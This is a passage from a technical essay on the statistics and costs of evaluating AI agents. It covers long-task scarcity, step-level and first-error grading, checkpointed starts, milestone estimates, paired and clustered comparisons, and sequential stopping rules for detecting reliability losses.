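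Researchers may also have to discard an entire batch of runs. Kapoor and colleagues discarded their results for one customer-service scaffold after discovering that its prompt contained examples from the benchmark. They also found that some companies change which model a name refers to without notice, so an outsider who spreads a comparison of two models over several weeks may end up testing more than two.

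### Too few long tasks

A tester with enough money may still not find enough long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

New models soon reached the limits of the larger collection. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable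 with these tasks.

More attempts at the same five tasks would hardly help. On tasks of about two hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose an agent shows the same pattern on very long tasks and passes the mixed ones half the time. Two-thirds of the variance then comes from differences between tasks, which repetition does not average out. The standard error of the agent's success rate, as an estimate for all tasks of that length, would be:

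| Design | Attempts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks, once each | 5 | 22 |
| 5 tasks, six times each | 30 | 19 |
| 5 tasks, without limit | unlimited | 18 |
| 30 different tasks, once each | 30 | 9 |

Thirty attempts are far more informative when they cover 30 tasks instead of five, although the model use costs about the same.

A comparison of two agents on the same five tasks is more precise than either agent's own interval suggests. But if the restriction's effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks, the comparison can detect only an average loss of about 12.5 points or more, even with unlimited attempts at each task.

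New long tasks are expensive to make. METR had measured human completion times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for human work in its July experiment, one human attempt at a 16-hour task costs $2,400. A developer who only compares two agents doesn't need human completion times, but still needs the tasks and a reliable way to grade them.

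METR added longer tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some would take humans far longer than anything in the original collection, and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, agents design new tests for AI systems and METR's researchers score the designs. Such tasks cover work that automatic graders cannot judge, but skilled staff must spend time on each attempt.

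### Who can pay for independent checks?

Almost any research group can afford the $240 needed to check whether one finished agent has twice the error rate of another on cheap tasks. Comparisons on longer tasks soon exceed an academic budget. Kapoor and colleagues had grants from several funders and free model use from OpenAI, yet they did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Many groups cannot afford the full PaperBench test, so OpenAI made a cheaper version that grades an agent's code without running it. That version still costs about $4,200 per evaluation.

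A company that spends $50 million training a model can afford a $4 million test. The survey warns that if only such companies can produce reliable results on the most expensive benchmarks, outside checks will be partial and sometimes absent.

Outsiders also lack access to the models. To check a claim that a restriction doesn't reduce reliability, they need a model trained without it, which a developer may have made only for the comparison and never released. If they trained their own pair of models, with and without the restriction, they would be testing it on a smaller model trained in a different way.

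Even invited evaluators can depend on the developer's data. After 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR published a report in November 2026 on whether AI was speeding up the company's research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that Anthropic's test scores were among METR's main evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of how much of the speedup came from AI, so readers of the public report have to rely on METR's judgement.

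Developers could make some checks much cheaper by publishing the result of every trajectory, labelled by task and training run. Outsiders could then use those results, instead of paying for new runs, to calculate the smallest loss the experiment could have detected. They would still have to trust that the developer had published every run. The EvalEval Coalition maintains a shared format for such records.

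## Can scoring individual steps replace running more long tasks?

A pass/fail test reduces a 200-step trajectory to a single result. A tester who knew every step at which the agents went wrong could distinguish 99% per-step reliability from 98% with 11 such trajectories per agent, while a tester who knew only which attempts passed would need 77. Automated graders are not yet accurate enough to achieve most of that reduction. Testers also still need full-length attempts, because tests of single steps or short stretches miss some of the ways agents fail and recover on long tasks.

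### Three records of one trajectory

For each attempt, a tester can record whether it passed, the step where the first ruinous error occurred, or a verdict on every step. Fisher information measures how much information each type of record provides about the error rate h. As before, x = hn is the expected number of ruinous errors over n steps.

The pass/fail formula is the one derived earlier, rewritten in terms of x. The other two follow from a simpler rule that when errors are rare and independent, the information equals the expected number of recorded errors divided by h². That expected number is 1 − e^(−x), the probability of at least one error, if only the first error is recorded, and x if every step is recorded.

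| Record | Information, in units of 1/h² | At 50% success (x = 0.69) | At x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | x² / (e^x − 1) | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Step of the first error | 1 − e^(−x) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Every step scored | x | 0.69 | 3 |

At the 50% horizon, finding the first error adds almost no information to the pass/fail result, and scoring every step increases it by less than half. At x = 3, where the agent passes 5% of its attempts, finding the first error doubles the information, and scoring every step multiplies it by more than six.

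The next table shows how many trajectories per agent are needed to distinguish 99% from 98%. The last two columns divide the 65 errors that Schoenfeld's formula requires by the average number of errors found in a pair of trajectories, one from each agent.

| Task length (steps) | Pass or fail | First error | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 243 | 235 | 218 |
| 50 | 64 | 63 | 44 |
| 100 | 50 | 44 | 22 |
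| 200 | 77 | 35 | 11 |
| 500 | about 1,200 | 33 | 4–5 |

Few 10-step trajectories contain more than one error, and knowing whether an error came at step 3 or step 8 barely changes the estimate. On 500-step tasks, both agents nearly always fail, but the better one makes its first error after about 100 steps on average and the worse one after about 50. A tester can detect that difference in a few dozen attempts. The first-error column cannot fall below 33, because each trajectory has only one first error.

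The "every step" column is optimistic because it counts later errors in a trajectory as independent evidence, when many are consequences of earlier ones. If each new error caused three more, a tester would need to count about 260 errors instead of 65. Counting only the new errors would help if graders could identify them. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, two language models sorted mistakes into causes and consequences and agreed only moderately (0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

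Step scores also count mistakes that the agent later repairs. If a restriction leaves the number of mistakes unchanged but makes the agent worse at repairing them, the agent's step scores will stay the same while its pass rate falls.

### What an imperfect grader does

Suppose a grader catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of good steps. If an agent's error rate is 1%, the grader flags 0.8 × 1% + 0.02 × 99%, or 2.78% of steps. If the error rate is 2%, the grader flags 3.56%. The apparent error ratio is therefore 1.28 instead of 2, so by Schoenfeld's formula the tester needs about 510 flagged steps instead of 65.

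| Errors caught | Good steps flagged | Apparent ratio | Flagged steps needed | Steps per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2.00 | 65 | 2,200 |
| 80% | 0% | 2.00 | 65 | 2,700 |
| 80% | 0.2% | 1.80 | 91 | 3,300 |
| 80% | 2% | 1.28 | 510 | 8,100 |
| 80% | 5% | 1.13 | 2,090 | 17,000 |

Missed errors do little damage, because the grader misses the same share for both agents and the ratio of their measured error rates stays at 2. False flags do far more damage because most steps are good. The better agent takes about 99 good steps for every bad one, so even a 2% false-flag rate produces more false flags than true ones.

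With the 2% grader, the 8,100 steps per agent equal 162 trajectories of 50 steps, while a reliable pass/fail test needs only 64 trajectories. The grader's scores are the better choice only on tasks longer than about 150 steps. The grader's disadvantage grows when agents are more reliable. If the true error rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, the rates measured with the same grader have a ratio of 1.04, and detecting the difference takes about 550,000 steps per agent, compared with 32,500 for a pass/fail test on 500-step tasks.

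A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them:

true error rate = (share of steps flagged − false-flag rate) / (share of errors caught − false-flag rate)

The correction is sensitive to errors in the estimated false-flag rate. If the tester estimates 1.5% when the true rate is 2%, the corrected ratio is 1.6 instead of 2. Measuring a 2% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 correct steps, each checked by hand.

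If a grader's error rates differ between the two agents, more testing will not remove the bias. A training restriction may change how a model writes its reasoning, and the grader may wrongly flag one style more often than the other. If both agents have a true error rate of 1% but the grader wrongly flags 2% of one agent's good steps and 3% of the other's, the second agent will seem to make 36% more errors.

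### How well can automated methods find the failing step?

Recording only the first error avoids most of these false flags. The final test shows which attempts failed, so the grader only has to find where each one went wrong. Several research groups have measured how often language models can do this.

The longest trajectories are in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,140 failed attempts at software, travel-planning, web and other tasks, averaging 156 steps. In each attempt, 22 computer science students marked the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. Half of these errors came at least 48 steps before the end. In one attempt to plan a trip, the agent read a nightly room price as the total for two nights. It later corrected a different mistake in the budget, but no check caught the wrong room cost.

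A model asked to read the whole record and name the failing step was right 7.6% of the time, and the best existing method reached 13.2%. Zhang and colleagues' method summarises the record in segments, picks out suspicious steps and rereads their original text. It then checks whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction. The method found the exact step in 24.1% of cases and came within five steps in 37.4%. On a 200-trajectory subset, stronger models raised the exact score only slightly, to 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3.

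Results on other collections depend heavily on the kind of failure. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li et al., 2026) trains a small model to rank steps by their wording. *FALAT* (Rafi, Ahasanuzzaman et al., 2026) traces how each step depends on earlier ones.

| Study | Source of failures | Average length (steps) | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | errors inserted by researchers | 6 | 90.9% |
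| Duan and colleagues | agents' own errors | 27 | 27.1% |
| Rafi and colleagues | agents' own errors, two sets | 22 | 46.0% and 29.1% |
| *Locating Hidden Failures*, best general model | agents' own errors, software and computer use | 28 and 33 | 26.8% and 32.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | agents' own errors | 156 | 24.1% |

The 90.9% result is a poor guide to real failures because an inserted error may stand out from the surrounding text and these records are very short. Rafi and colleagues' method also did much worse on long records. When Zhang and colleagues ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it found the exact step in only 2.8% of their records. The tasks also differed, so length may not explain the whole drop.

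People also disagree about which step failed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. Experts settled the disagreements, but an automated method can't be much more precise than the labels used to judge it.

A tester can estimate an error rate without knowing the exact step where a run went wrong. If the first ruinous error comes after 100 steps on average, placing it five steps too late hardly changes the estimate, but placing it 50 steps too late does. Most of the answers in Zhang and colleagues' test were more than five steps off. A grader that guesses the step at random adds no information to the pass/fail result.

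Graders trained to score steps may do better than general models. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, a four-billion-parameter model trained on human labels located first mistakes more accurately than six much larger general models. Some of the larger models were biased toward flagging sound attempts, and others toward missing real failures. A tester could use a trained grader after checking it against human labels of steps by both the restricted and the unrestricted agent.

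### Starting in the middle of a task

A tester who suspects that a restriction causes harm late in a task can skip the early steps by having the test software save the task partway through and start each agent from that point. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training software agents, saves the files and the text in the agent's context after every turn. To resume, it starts a fresh virtual machine from the saved files and gives the agent the matching context. Consecutive copies share unchanged data, so each new copy takes up little space. Many attempts can start from one copy without affecting each other.

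*RippleCP* (2026) reports that saving a coding task takes 4.4 seconds on average and restoring it takes 9.7 seconds, with compressed copies of about 14 megabytes. These copies don't include running programs. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a way to save those too, including a browser's memory, but notes that a restored task may still run differently if it uses outside services.

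The larger saving is in steps. In the earlier example, a restricted agent matched the unrestricted one for 100 steps, then its per-step reliability fell from 99.5% to 99%. Detecting the loss took 151 trajectories of 200 steps per agent, or about 30,000 steps. If both agents instead start from saved states at step 100 and run for 100 more steps, the unrestricted agent passes 61% of the time and the restricted agent 37%. The tester then needs 64 attempts per agent, or 6,400 steps. Preparing the states takes extra work, but the tester can reuse them in later comparisons.

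Scoring individual steps can replace long runs only if the reliability loss still appears when an agent inherits the first 100 steps from another agent or a person. A weakness caused by long contexts should appear, because the inherited context is just as long. Self-conditioning, in which an agent makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones, would not appear if the inherited history contains no mistakes. The test would also miss problems the agent creates for itself, such as writing confusing code at step 40 and misreading it at step 140.

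Tests of agents that operate phones and websites often check one action at a time. The tester shows the agent each screen from a recorded solution and compares its next action with the recorded one. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) points out that such tests assume the agent stays on the recorded path and give it a history it did not produce. *GUI-Libra* (2026) adds that the tests accept only the recorded action, even when several others would work.

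Both problems can distort the results. In *UItron* (2025), agents consistently scored higher on live phone apps than on recorded screens, probably because they could explore and recover from mistakes in the live apps, whereas one wrong action on the recorded screens failed the whole task. *UI-S1* (2025) found that two standard tests on recorded screens correlated only weakly with live results, while its own "semi-online" test accounted for 93% of the variation in them. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning* proposes a similar test, which puts the agent's own earlier actions and reasoning into its history wherever they match the recording. A high correlation across models of widely different ability does not mean that such a test can detect a small difference between two similar models.

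### Starting just after a mistake

A test can measure recovery if it starts from states saved just after a mistake, but not if it starts from states taken from clean solutions. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 4,568 attempts by ten models at customer-service, tool-use and app tasks. From these, it selected 129 points at which an agent had just made an error, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. The software had reported success, so nothing warned the agent. Twelve models then continued from these points, with four levels of help ranging from none to a repair plan.

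The best model fully recovered in 16% of its unaided attempts and 27% of those with a repair plan. A full recovery meant correcting the error and completing the task without causing other damage. In tasks with a simulated user, the model also had to tell the user about the error. In the app tasks, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed under pass/fail scoring had left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment.

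Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129 errors and proved that 15 could not be fixed. They could not determine whether the rest were fixable. A tester comparing two agents should therefore look separately at the errors with a known fix, since the others may only dilute the difference between the agents.

This kind of comparison gives both agents the same errors to recover from, so it can reveal a loss in recovery that step scores miss. However, it needs a large collection of errors. If two agents each made one attempt at 129 independent errors, the test could detect a drop in recovery from 16% to about 5%, but not a much smaller drop. The results also don't measure how often an agent makes such errors, because Dokme and colleagues chose them for variety. Most continuations start from another model's error, which an agent may find easier or harder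 to notice than its own.

### Estimating success from milestones

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimated an agent's chance of completing dangerous tasks that it almost always fails. They divided each task into milestones, started the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each one, and multiplied the success rates together.

Suppose a task has two equally long halves and the agent passes each 10% of the time, so its overall success rate is 1%. An estimate of that rate from 100 full attempts has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, as large as the rate itself. Attempting each half 100 times takes about the same amount of work, and multiplying the two measured pass rates gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.43 points.

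Milestone scoring gains precision for the same reason that step scoring does. If errors are independent, cutting a task with x = 3 into six equal stretches raises the information from 0.47 to 2.3 for the same number of steps, close to the 3 available from scoring every step. Cutting a task at the 50% horizon into five stretches raises the information only from 0.48 to 0.65. Milestones are therefore most useful on tasks that the agent usually fails.

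In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked milestone-based estimates of success rates against full attempts on ten tasks, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times. When they counted a full attempt as a success only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone, in order, nine of the ten success rates fell within the 97.5% confidence intervals of the milestone estimates. When they graded only the final answer, seven of the ten fell outside, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low.

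In a scavenger hunt through folders of puzzles, for example, the milestone estimate of the success rate was 39%, but the agent reached the right final answer in 79% of full attempts. Agents can often solve a task while skipping a milestone or reaching milestones in a different order. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should favour the method, and they expect larger errors on work such as debugging a big program, where an agent can fix the faults in any order.

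The quality of the starting states matters too. In the one task that failed the stricter check, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. Later attempts started from those solutions, and the final estimate was 0.1%, although the true rate was 1%. When later attempts started from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%.

Multiplying stage success rates can also misestimate the success rate for the whole task when the stages share a hidden cause. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which everything goes right in 10% of runs and everything goes wrong in the other 90%. Separate tests of two milestones each give a success rate of 10%, and multiplying them gives 1%, although the agent completes the whole task 10% of the time.

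They also reanalysed a DeepMind test in which an agent failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the result implies under their model, with 97.5% confidence, that it has less than a 1% chance of completing the task within 185 milestone attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same claim holds for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent would do no better from states it reaches itself than from the prepared ones, which tests from prepared states cannot check.

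An error in the milestone method does less harm to a comparison of two agents if it affects both equally. But a restriction might make an agent worse at finding alternative routes without changing its performance on any prescribed milestone. The milestone estimates would then show no loss, and the tester could detect it only by running both agents on the whole task.

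## Which test designs need fewer runs?

Testing both agents on the same tasks can halve the number of trajectories a comparison needs. Stopping the test as soon as the evidence is clear saves roughly another 40% to 55% on average. Testers can also drop uninformative tasks or end attempts early, but those methods mostly preserve the ranking of very different agents, and some introduce errors as large as the loss the tester wants to detect.

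### Giving both agents the same tasks

When each agent attempts its own random selection of tasks, as the two-proportion formula assumes, one may score higher only because it got easier tasks. In a *paired comparison*, both agents attempt the same tasks, and the tester analyses the difference on each one. Miller gives the variance of the average difference over n tasks as

variance = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)] / n

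Var(A) and Var(B) are the variances of the two agents' scores. The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the agents tend to score low on the same tasks. If all tasks are equally difficult, the covariance is zero and pairing does not reduce the number of runs needed.

Suppose two agents each attempt the same 500 tasks once. Both pass 260 and both fail 165. Only the unrestricted agent passes another 50, and only the restricted agent passes the other 25. Their scores are 62% and 57%. If we treat the runs as separate samples, the standard error of the five-point gap is 3.1 points, so the gap is 1.6 standard errors from zero and not significant. If we pair the runs by task, the standard error falls to 1.7 points, and the same gap is 2.9 standard errors from zero.

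*McNemar's test* gives the same result using only the 75 tasks on which the agents disagree. If the agents were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split of 50 to 25 would be very unlikely.

Pairing removes the effect of differences in task difficulty, but each attempt still involves chance. Two runs of the same agent disagree on a share of tasks equal to twice the within-task variance. For the coding agents in the KTH experiment, that share is about 12% for Devstral-2 in nano-agent and 22% for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym. Many of the 75 disagreements above could therefore be due to chance. Using the same random seed for both agents doesn't help, because different models soon produce different text from the same seed.

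The benefit of pairing depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. If the restriction harms all tasks about equally, pairing reduces the number of tasks needed by roughly that share, about half for DeepSWE-preview and three-quarters for Devstral-2. The reduction is smaller when the harm varies with difficulty. In the earlier example where uneven difficulty raised the number of trajectories per agent from 55 to 166, pairing lowers it to about 106.

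Miller's example understates the benefit of pairing. It assumes that each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. The paper gives the paired variance as 1/9, but its formula gives 1/6 − 2/24, or 1/12. Detecting a three-point difference therefore takes about 727 questions, not the published 969.

A tester can pair results only if the result for each task is recorded. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for such tests, reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions. After correction for all 36 comparisons between models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Only average scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. A paired test might have shown more of the gaps to be significant.

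### Question noise and answer noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and divided the noise in each comparison into two parts. *Data noise* comes from the choice of questions, and *prediction noise* is Wang's name for within-task variation. Pairing reduces data noise, and averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

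| Analysis | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer each | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Either method alone reduces the standard error moderately, and the two together cut it to a third or less. The last column shows the smallest observed difference that would be statistically significant. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 1.4 times as large.

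Wang found that on most benchmarks, when each model attempts each task once, the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is model accuracy. That is half the unpaired variance, so a tester without pilot data can plan for about half as many tasks as an unpaired test would need.

Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, especially for closely related models. Wang used the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified to compare two models trained from the same starting point. With one attempt at each bug, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero. Averaging the results of five consecutive saved versions of each model raised this to 3.5 standard errors. The standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. If the within-task variance was similar to that of the KTH agents, the true difference between the two models varied across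 tasks with a standard deviation of about 6 to 8 points, so the 10 points assumed in earlier examples is plausible, perhaps slightly pessimistic.

The 3.5 standard errors apply only to those two models, because neither pairing nor averaging removes luck in training. Wang points out that this luck can affect many questions at once.

*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) raises a related concern about McNemar's test, which treats each pass or failure as fixed and so does not measure how much a repeated run would differ. The researchers therefore ran part of their experiment three times. If attempts are independent, the test's false-alarm rate is still correct, because lucky passes and unlucky failures are already counted among the disagreements. Repeating runs still helps to measure how many disagreements are due to luck and to catch faults that affect a whole run.

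### Tasks that come in groups

Tasks from the same source often succeed or fail together. The 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, and an agent that misunderstands one project may fail many of its bugs. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which treat the group as the independent unit. For a paired comparison, the tester subtracts the average difference from the difference on each task, adds up the results within each group, and calculates

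clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared group totals) / n

Suppose the 500 tasks in the earlier example come from 25 projects with 20 tasks each. The unrestricted agent leads by 25 tasks, an average of one per project. If it leads by eight tasks in each of three projects, by one in a fourth and by none in the rest, the differences from that average are 7, 7, 7, 0 and, for the other 21 projects, −1. Their squares add up to 168, so the standard error is √168 / 500, or 2.6 points. The five-point gap is now only 1.9 standard errors and no longer significant. The restriction clearly hurts on those three projects, but the evidence that it would hurt on projects outside the test is weaker than it first appeared.

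The correction can be large. Miller found that clustered standard errors for Anthropic's models were about three times the ordinary ones on DROP, which has many questions about each passage, and 1.9 times on MGSM, which has the same math problems in several languages. On RACE-H, a set of school reading tests, they were only 10% larger.

Repeated attempts at one task form a group too. If an agent makes five attempts at each of 100 tasks and the intraclass correlation is 0.5, the 500 results contain as much information about tasks in general as 167 independent results. The tester should average the attempts at each task, then compare the 100 averages.

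### More tasks, more attempts or more models?

If suitable tasks already exist, a tester should use as many as possible and attempt each once. Adding a task reduces both the task term and the attempt term in the variance formula for comparing training recipes, while repeating a task reduces only the attempt term.

New tasks cost money to write, however. Setting the derivative of the variance to zero for a fixed budget gives the best number of attempts by each agent at each task:

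attempts per task = √( (within-task variance / variance of task-specific differences) × (cost of a task / cost of an attempt) )

Suppose a developer has $100,000 to compare two finished agents. Writing a task costs $400 and an attempt costs $20. The within-task variance is 0.1, and the restriction's effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks (a variance of 0.01). The formula gives √(10 × 20), or about 14 attempts.

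| Attempts per task by each agent | Tasks the budget allows | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 227 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 178 | 5.1 |
| 14 | 104 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 41 | 5.2 |

Here, if a developer wrote as many tasks as possible and ran each one once, the smallest loss they could detect would be about twice as large as under the best plan. That smallest detectable loss changes fairly little near the optimum, so either four or 50 attempts per task would be acceptable.

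The same calculation shows when to stop testing one model and train another. If the test has enough tasks, the best number of attempts per trained model is

attempts per model = √( (within-task variance / training-run variance) × (cost of a training run / cost of an attempt) )

With a standard deviation of 1 point between training runs and small models that cost $2,500 each to train, this gives about 1,170 attempts per model if each attempt costs $1.84, and about 73 if each costs $466, the PaperBench price. Any money left after that many attempts is better spent on more training runs.

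### Why repeated checks raise the false-alarm rate

Checking results as they come in and stopping once the difference is significant causes extra false alarms with an ordinary test. If two agents are equally good, the measured difference still varies by chance, and each check is another opportunity for it to appear significant. With evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% for two checks, 14% for five, 19% for ten and 25% for 20. A tester who could continue forever would eventually find a significant difference between equally good agents.

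A *sequential test* lets researchers stop early under a stricter rule set in advance. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares two specific hypotheses by calculating how much more likely the results are under one than under the other.

Suppose a tester knows from long experience that the unrestricted agent's per-step error rate is 1%, and wants to find out whether the restricted agent's rate is 1% or 2%. Each test is a 50-step task that ends in a pass or a failure.

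1. The tester calculates the chance of each result. An agent with a 1% error rate fails 39.5% of the tasks, and one with a 2% rate fails 63.6%.
2. The running ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 63.6 / 39.5, or 1.61, and each pass multiplies it by 36.4 / 60.5, or 0.60.
3. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the tester stops and concludes that the error rate is 2% if the ratio reaches 0.80 / 0.05, or 16.
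4. The tester stops and concludes that the rate is 1% if the ratio falls to 0.20 / 0.95, or 0.21.
5. Between those boundaries, the agent attempts another task.

Six failures in a row would end the test, and so would four passes in a row. Mixed results take longer.

To distinguish error rates of 1% and 1.1% with these tasks, a fixed one-sided test needs about 1,675 trajectories from the restricted agent. By Wald's approximations, the sequential test needs an average of about 1,030 if the rate is 1.1% and 730 if it is 1%, which is 38% or 56% fewer. Even the fixed test needs far fewer than the 4,270 per agent given earlier, because it is one-sided and the unrestricted agent's error rate is already known. The percentage reduction from sequential testing is smaller when one error rate is twice the other, because each result changes the likelihood ratio so much that it usually jumps well past the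 boundary.

An individual test can still run longer than the fixed one, so the tester needs a budget that covers the worst case. Stopping at the lower boundary shows only that 1% fits the results much better than 1.1%, so the true rate could still be 1.03%.

### Sequential tests for agents

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, applied Wald's test to *regression testing*, which checks whether a change has made an agent worse. Bhardwaj estimates that a fixed test needs about 100 attempts per scenario to detect a ten-point drop with 90% power. A suite of 50 scenarios would then take 5,000 attempts and cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 per attempt. In experiments with five models and three scenarios, Wald's test needed 78% fewer attempts than a fixed test.

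That figure is probably too optimistic for small losses. By Wald's formulas, sequential testing saves about half the runs when the agent's true reliability matches one of the two hypotheses, and much more only when it is clearly above or below both. The experiments also used very cheap tasks, at about three cents per attempt (7,605 attempts for $227).

Bhardwaj also proposes comparing *behavioural fingerprints*, numerical summaries of what an agent did in each trajectory, and reports 86% power in a case where pass/fail results had none. But a training restriction may change how an agent works without making it less reliable. A fingerprint test would detect that change too, so it can't show whether the restriction reduced reliability.

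In practice, both agents' error rates are usually unknown. *PACE* (2026) handles this by combining early stopping with pairing. It was designed to test whether an agent's revision of its own prompts or code is good enough to keep. The method works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and, at each task on which the two agents disagree, bets part of it on one of them. If the agents are equally good, the bets are fair and wealth stays at 1 on average, so it can reach 20 in at most one test in 20. A tester who stops only at 20 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% or below, however often they check.

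To test a restriction, the tester bets on the unrestricted agent. With per-step reliabilities of 99% and 98% and equally difficult 50-step tasks, that agent wins about 73% of the disagreements. The best stake is 46% of current wealth, and wealth reaches 20 after roughly 55 tasks on average. A fixed one-sided test with 80% power needs about 50 tasks. A betting test saves nothing if the loss is exactly the size the tester planned for, but it ends much sooner if the loss is larger, and the tester can extend it if the result is unclear.

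*AV-AIVAT* (2026) uses early stopping for agents that play games with hidden information, such as poker, and claims a 74-fold saving in its title. The method also corrects each game's result for part of the luck involved. Coding tasks offer no obvious way to do this, so testers should not expect similar savings there. The paper also lists what outsiders need to check an early-stopping claim, and this list applies to coding tasks too. It includes every corrected outcome up to the stopping point, the stopping rule, the confidence level and the test's settings.

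When tasks run in parallel, easy ones often finish first, so the earliest results are not a random sample. The tester should fix a random order in advance and count results in that order, even if tasks later in the order finish sooner.

### Choosing tasks of middling difficulty

Tasks that nearly all agents pass or nearly all fail contribute little to a comparison. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. This rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. An eighth, SciCode, had only four of its 65 tasks in that range.

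The shorter tests ranked agents in nearly the same order as the full ones, with rank correlations mostly above 0.9. They predicted full scores less well, especially for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds. Even the best selection methods reversed the order of about 10% of agent pairs in the hardest of five checks. Ndzomga recommends the rule for rankings but advises against it for claims about absolute capability.

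A high rank correlation, like high leaderboard reliability, is of little help in comparing two versions of one model. To illustrate with a small loss, suppose a benchmark has 300 tasks, of which the unrestricted agent passes a third 95% of the time, a third 50% of the time and a third 5% of the time. The restriction raises the error rate by 20% on every task. A comparison has 80% power when the expected difference is 2.8 standard errors.

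| Design | Trajectories per agent | Expected difference (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 tasks, once | 300 | 1.2 |
| The 100 middling tasks, once | 100 | 0.9 |
| The 100 middling tasks, three times | 300 | 1.6 |

Dropping the other 200 tasks makes the loss harder to detect if the freed runs go unused. Using those runs for repeated attempts at the middling tasks makes the loss easier to detect, and this design reaches a given power with about 45% fewer trajectories than the full benchmark. The calculation covers only these particular tasks, so it leaves out the uncertainty that having fewer tasks adds if the restriction's effect varies between them.

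Selecting tasks by earlier agents' pass rates can also hide a loss, because the tasks dropped for nearly always failing may include the longest ones. A restriction that weakens an agent only after step 100 would then have little effect on the score. The tester can reduce this risk by keeping some tasks of every length and kind. Any pilot runs used to select tasks should be left out of the final comparison, since counting them can bias one agent's score.

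### Ending attempts early

The outcome of an attempt is often predictable before the attempt ends. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a 45-step attempt in which the agent made the correct repair at step 23 and spent the remaining steps testing it. They trained two classifiers on more than 21,000 trajectories from earlier agents, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. Both classifiers make a new prediction after each step, based on features such as recent errors, repeated actions and the amount of text the agent has written. When either classifier's confidence is high enough, the software stops the attempt and records the predicted result.

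On SWE-bench Verified, the method stopped 35% of attempts early and predicted their outcomes with 95% accuracy. It saved 26% of the steps and changed each agent's score by 1.1 points on average. The ranking of 16 agents stayed almost the same. On the other two benchmarks, TerminalBench and Toolathlon, it saved between 13% and 25% of the steps.

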